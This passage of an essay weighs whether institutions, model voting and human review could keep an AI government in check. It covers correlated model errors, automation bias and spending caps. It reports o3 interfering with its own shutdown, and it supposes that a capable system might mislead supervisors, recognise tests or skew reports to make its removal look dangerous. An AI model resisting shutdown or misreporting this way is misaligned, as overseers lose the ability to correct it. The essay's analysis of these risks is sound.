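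Some official decisions are legally binding without a human approving each one. German law has allowed fully automated administrative decisions since 2017, but only where a specific law permits them and the decision involves no discretion. Conventional programs, not language models, usually make these decisions. None of the AI systems in Tirana, Abu Dhabi, Sofia or Astana has the authority to make binding decisions on contested policy questions without human approval.

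### Would a more capable system have done better?

A more capable AI system would probably have avoided some of these mistakes. A current language model that read Australia's social security law could plausibly notice that it required the use of fortnightly income figures. In Michigan, an AI agent could have tried a second address or phoned people before treating their failure to respond as evidence of guilt.

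But these failures often had causes other than a lack of intelligence. Australian government lawyers had noticed the flaw in averaging, and the government went ahead with the scheme anyway. A better model would not have spared the Dutch parents from the all-or-nothing rule. If the training records reflected greater suspicion of foreigners, a more capable model might have learned that bias more accurately. It could also have made the bias harder to detect, by inferring nationality from other details after engineers had removed it.

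The scandals are also a biased sample, because governments hold inquiries into systems that harm many people but not into ones that work correctly, such as a program that renews fishing licences. Counting scandals therefore can't show how often automated government fails.

These cases are even weaker evidence about an AI system acting as sole executive. Robodebt had no goal to pursue by unexpected means, and it could not mislead its supervisors or recognise a test. A capable agent might do all three, so it could fail in ways that no benefits program has, though it might also do work that these programs could not.

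Slow correction of mistakes is more likely to carry over to an AI government. Even Michigan's agency took nearly two years to stop, and the people it accused knew whether they had cheated. Australians could sometimes check the government's claim against their own payslips. Citizens would have no similar record to check an AI government's decision on interest rates or a defence treaty.

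## Could institutions make up for an unreliable machine, as they do for human rulers?

The strongest reply to the infeasibility argument starts from the fact that most countries function without engineering guarantees about their human rulers. No country has a specification for its prime minister, a proof that she is safe or a test of how she would behave in a war. Citizens can't check a human government's decisions on interest rates against their payslips either. Courts, elections and other institutions limit the damage that unreliable people do in office, so perhaps they could also limit the damage from an unreliable machine. If so, the standard for rulers in the argument's first premise is too high.

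### The limits of human rulers

*The Human Governance Problem* (Atreides, 2023) argues that government has become too complex for the human mind. The American tariff schedule ran to 4,334 pages in 2022, and bills in Congress often approach or exceed 1,000 pages. States in the American south-west have shared out 15 million acre-feet of Colorado River water a year since 1922, although the river carries less than that on average.

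Atreides concludes that governments need artificial general intelligence, but offers only examples, and the river is a poor one. Anybody can compare the two figures. The states have kept the allocation partly because none of them wants less water, and they would also refuse a cut proposed by a cleverer planner.

Philip Tetlock measured political judgement by collecting forecasts over about two decades from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that they did worse than simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue.

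People make mistakes in routine decisions too. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) audited 188 debt cases that creditors had won by default in a Los Angeles court, usually because the debtor never responded. The court should not have given judgment in 4% of the cases, and should have awarded less in another 10%. Its attorneys have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen requirements.

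A machine therefore doesn't have to be nearly perfect to match a human government. But this evidence also suggests that leaders' good judgement isn't the main reason countries function. The economist Amartya Sen pointed out that no functioning democracy with a free press has had a major famine. In China, tens of millions of people starved between 1959 and 1961, partly because officials reported harvests that didn't exist and few people dared to contradict them. A country is protected when somebody can discover a mistake and force the government to change course.

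### Which institutions would still work

Divided powers work because people in different branches want different things and make different mistakes. James Madison wrote in 1788 that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition". If one model drafts the budget, audits it and advises the parliament that votes on it, all three offices rely on the same judgement.

Elections work partly because politicians fear losing, and a machine may not have that fear. But elections also remove whoever has governed badly, whether or not they feared losing. Voters could replace an AI system the way they replace a party, provided the alternative isn't just a new version of the same model.

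Courts would probably adapt best. A judge can annul an unlawful decision without understanding neural networks, and engineers could then correct every copy of the system at once. The main difficulty is volume. If a fault takes 90 working days to discover, an official who decides 20 cases a day and gets 1% wrong will have made 18 bad decisions by then. A machine with the same error rate that decides 10,000 cases a day will have made 9,000, and a court may not be able to hear that many appeals.

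Judges also need reasons they can check. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* and found that only about half of the legal provisions the models cited were correct. The others were the wrong provision or did not exist. The models had no access to legal texts, so a real system should do better.

A parliament can make a machine wait for consultations and second readings as easily as it can make a minister wait. The delay gives critics time to find mistakes, but it removes the speed that makes the machine attractive. An AI government could also lose an informal safeguard if machines replace the officials who might refuse to carry out an order.

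### Voting among AI systems

A country could try to recreate divided powers by having several AI systems vote. If three systems each get 5% of decisions wrong and their errors are independent, the chance of a wrong majority is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.007

or about 0.7%. The first term is the chance that exactly two systems are wrong, and the second is the chance that all three are. Three identical copies are always wrong together, so their majority still errs 5% of the time.

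Real systems fall between these extremes. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on whether to approve claims, mathematical solutions and computer programs. They treat each vote as the result of a hidden score, and the correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation in scores that the systems have in common. The median correlation was 1.00 for repeated runs of one model, and voting among three runs gained almost nothing. It was about 0.6 for open models from different families.

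In their model, if each system is right with probability p, the error rate of a majority of infinitely many systems is

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The table applies this model to systems that each err 5% of the time.

| Voters | Wrong majorities |
|---|---|
| Three independent systems | 0.7% |
| Three systems with a correlation of 0.6 | 3.1% |
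| Infinitely many systems with a correlation of 0.6 | 1.7% |
| Any number of identical copies | 5% |

Voting among three systems from different families would therefore remove less than 40% of the errors, compared with about 85% if they were independent.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a similar problem in nine models from seven families. The models answered questions such as whether one sentence follows from another. If the errors of k models have an average correlation of r, the panel is worth about

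k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent votes. With nine models and an r of 0.39, that is 2.2 votes, and adding more models of this kind could never raise it above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, although nine independent judges of their quality would almost never be wrong together. Human annotators did better on the same measure, with 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes. That comparison favours people, because the correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had said.

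The test by Manrique and colleagues is closer to government work. On multiple-choice questions about Colombian law, a majority vote of all 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 90.5%. The panel did worse partly because it included weak models, but models that got a question wrong also chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote couldn't identify which one was right.

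Better models may not make voting more useful. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models and found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Better models make fewer mistakes, but other models are less likely to catch the ones that remain. Checking whether a model gives the same answer each time may not help either. In a small sample, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models tended to repeat the wrong answers they shared.

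A stricter voting rule can still be useful. Suppose three systems with a correlation of 0.6 each approve 5% of bad proposals and reject 5% of good ones. If all three must agree, about 0.8% of bad proposals pass, but about 11% of good ones fail. That may be worthwhile for payments that nobody can recover, but it would reject too many valid applications for parking permits. Li and Hai found that most of the improvement over simple majorities came from choosing the rule based on how harmful each kind of mistake is.

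### Do people catch a machine's errors?

A person should be more independent of a model than another model would be, but only if they don't just accept the model's output. One risk is automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount evidence against it.

This bias can be very strong. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

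Other experiments have found much less deference. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) had people identify aircraft and then gave them advice. Members of the public followed wrong AI advice in 9% of trials, and cadets at the American military academy West Point did so in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. These figures cover the easier rounds, in which people could check the answer by looking at the picture. The cadets' training may explain their lower rate, but they also took part three years later, after AI tools had become more familiar.

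Officials may not trust algorithms more than they trust experts. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021) tested 1,345 Dutch civil servants shortly after the childcare benefits scandal and found no sign that they followed an algorithm's advice more readily than a human expert's. However, the scandal may have made them unusually cautious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable.

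Reviewers do best when they can check the evidence quickly. Worledge and colleagues gave some of their 66 law students an AI assistant that quoted the relevant passages from each debt case. These students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than the others and about 26% faster. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some that unaided students avoided. The students had up to ten minutes per case, which is more time than the court's attorneys have.

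Reviewers become less careful when they have many requests to review. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of the company's programming agent approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. But according to the blog Hyrax, Anthropic also tested people with dangerous commands, and they stopped only 143 out of 1,053. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while an automatic filter blocked 89%. Anthropic published its data to support replacing manual approval, so an independent test would be useful.

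*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking for approval more often can make a system less safe. It also found that reviewers agreed only moderately about which of 125 actions were risky. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) partly blames designers, who give little thought to what a reviewer needs and build agents to present their own processing. According to Hyrax, users of Anthropic's agent reject 39% of its plans, so people may pay more attention to one important choice than to many small ones.

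Microsoft has argued that agents should send only higher-impact or uncertain actions to people for review, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. This saves reviewers' attention, but people may be least helpful when the model is uncertain. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions where a model had low confidence. Showing them the model's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points when the model was right, but did not significantly improve it when the model was wrong. Attackers could also flood reviewers with requests until they stop reading, a danger the Singapore Consensus mentions.

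A more reliable machine may also make its supervisors less alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a research review that found people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. A licensing office could counter this by mixing deliberate errors into the cases and measuring how many its reviewers catch.

Such an office could probably hire enough people to review its decisions seriously. If it handled a million applications a year, about 40 full-time reviewers could spend four minutes on each. Giving each case 14 minutes, roughly what the Los Angeles auditors needed, would take nearly 150 reviewers. Hiring more people wouldn't help a head of government who has ten minutes to make a single decision about war, and advisers who all rely on the same system would add little.

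### Taking power back

All these safeguards depend on people being able to stop using the machine. When a human minister leaves office, the civil service stays and somebody else takes over. If a machine has replaced the civil service, there may be nobody left who can do the work.

Governments already struggle to replace much simpler systems. In April 2020, New Jersey's governor appealed for volunteers who knew COBOL, a programming language from 1959, because unemployment claims were overwhelming the state's decades-old computers. Worledge and colleagues warn of a related problem in courts, where software that is expensive to change can slow changes in the law, and they call this problem unsolved.

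People also lose skills they stop using. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that supervisors may eventually lose the knowledge they need to judge a system's work. There is some evidence of this in medicine. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported that after Polish doctors began using AI in colonoscopies, the share of procedures done without it in which they found precancerous growths fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so other changes may explain part of the drop, but it covered only a few months.

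The machine might also make its own removal harder. In 2025, the research group Palisade reported that OpenAI's o3 interfered with its own shutdown in 7 of 100 runs, despite instructions to allow it. That model is now old, and human rulers have done much worse to stay in power. Officials could also cut off a machine's access from outside. But a system that writes the reports on its own performance could make its removal look more dangerous than it is, even if it never interfered with a shutdown.

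Regular practice would help. A tax office could work without its AI system for one week every quarter to check whether its staff could still cope. It would have to pay enough trained people to do this, so it would lose part of the savings expected from automation.

### More limited designs

A country doesn't have to choose between a human government and an AI president. The table compares four ways to limit a system's power.

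| Design | Obstacles it eases | Obstacles it leaves | Is it AI government? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Specification and robustness, because officials can reject a bad proposal | Automation bias and weak predictions | No, unless officials approve everything |
| Binding power over reversible decisions | Specification, prediction and verification, because the task is narrow and feedback is quick | Manipulation, and one error repeated many times | Yes, in that field |
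| Caps and expiry dates | Verification, because the possible loss has a limit | Bad decisions within the limits, and dependence | Yes, within the limits |
| Staged expansion | Verification of frequent decisions | Rare crises, new model versions and less alert supervisors | Yes, and increasingly so |

Advice is the easiest design to introduce. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) found that in a Peruvian environmental agency, suggested completion dates raised the share of cases that staff finished on time by about 4 percentage points. When an algorithm assigned cases instead of managers, that share fell by 5 points. The two changes affected different parts of the work, so this isn't a clean comparison of advice and control, but the managers apparently had information that the algorithm lacked.

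An AI adviser becomes an AI government once officials only sign what it proposes. Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* points out that the official who signs may still be responsible on paper. If the machine's proposals take effect unless somebody vetoes them, it already has something very close to binding power, particularly if reviewers reject only 3% of what they see.

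A system whose binding power was limited to reversible decisions could grant licences or schedule inspections, and people would handle refusals. But a decision that is easy to reverse in one case may be hard to reverse in 400,000. Australia could refund the money it had wrongly claimed through Robodebt, but it could not undo the years of worry the claims had caused. This limit therefore has to cover the total effect of the decisions as well as each one separately.

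A spending cap limits the damage an AI government can do, even if nobody knows the system's goals. If the system can pay out at most £1 million a day and auditors find any fault within 90 days, it can lose at most £90 million. Engineers could also prove that the payment software enforces the cap. Enforcing it requires only a running total of payments, whereas the safe policies that Berdoz and Wattenhofer propose require predicting the consequences of every action. A cap works less well for harm that can't be measured in money, such as a wrongful arrest.

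An expiry date makes the government decide again whether to keep the system. Ovadya and colleagues describe a similar limit for democratic bodies, whose decisions could be binding for two years or until some condition is met. For a machine, the safest default would be for its authority to lapse unless parliament votes to renew it. But parliament would have little choice if a lapse would stop benefit payments the next morning.

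Staged expansion would suit a licensing office, where the system could start with one town. But its record on licences would be little evidence of how it would set taxes, and the expansion would have to stop short of decisions about war, because no system can build up a record on those.

A country could use all four designs and have machines run hundreds of offices under a human cabinet. AI would then govern each office's field, but not the country as a whole. Once an AI system can declare war or leave a currency union without human approval, none of the four designs can undo its worst mistake. If people keep those decisions, they keep the hardest part of governing, and they may have less practice for it because machines do the routine work from which officials now learn.
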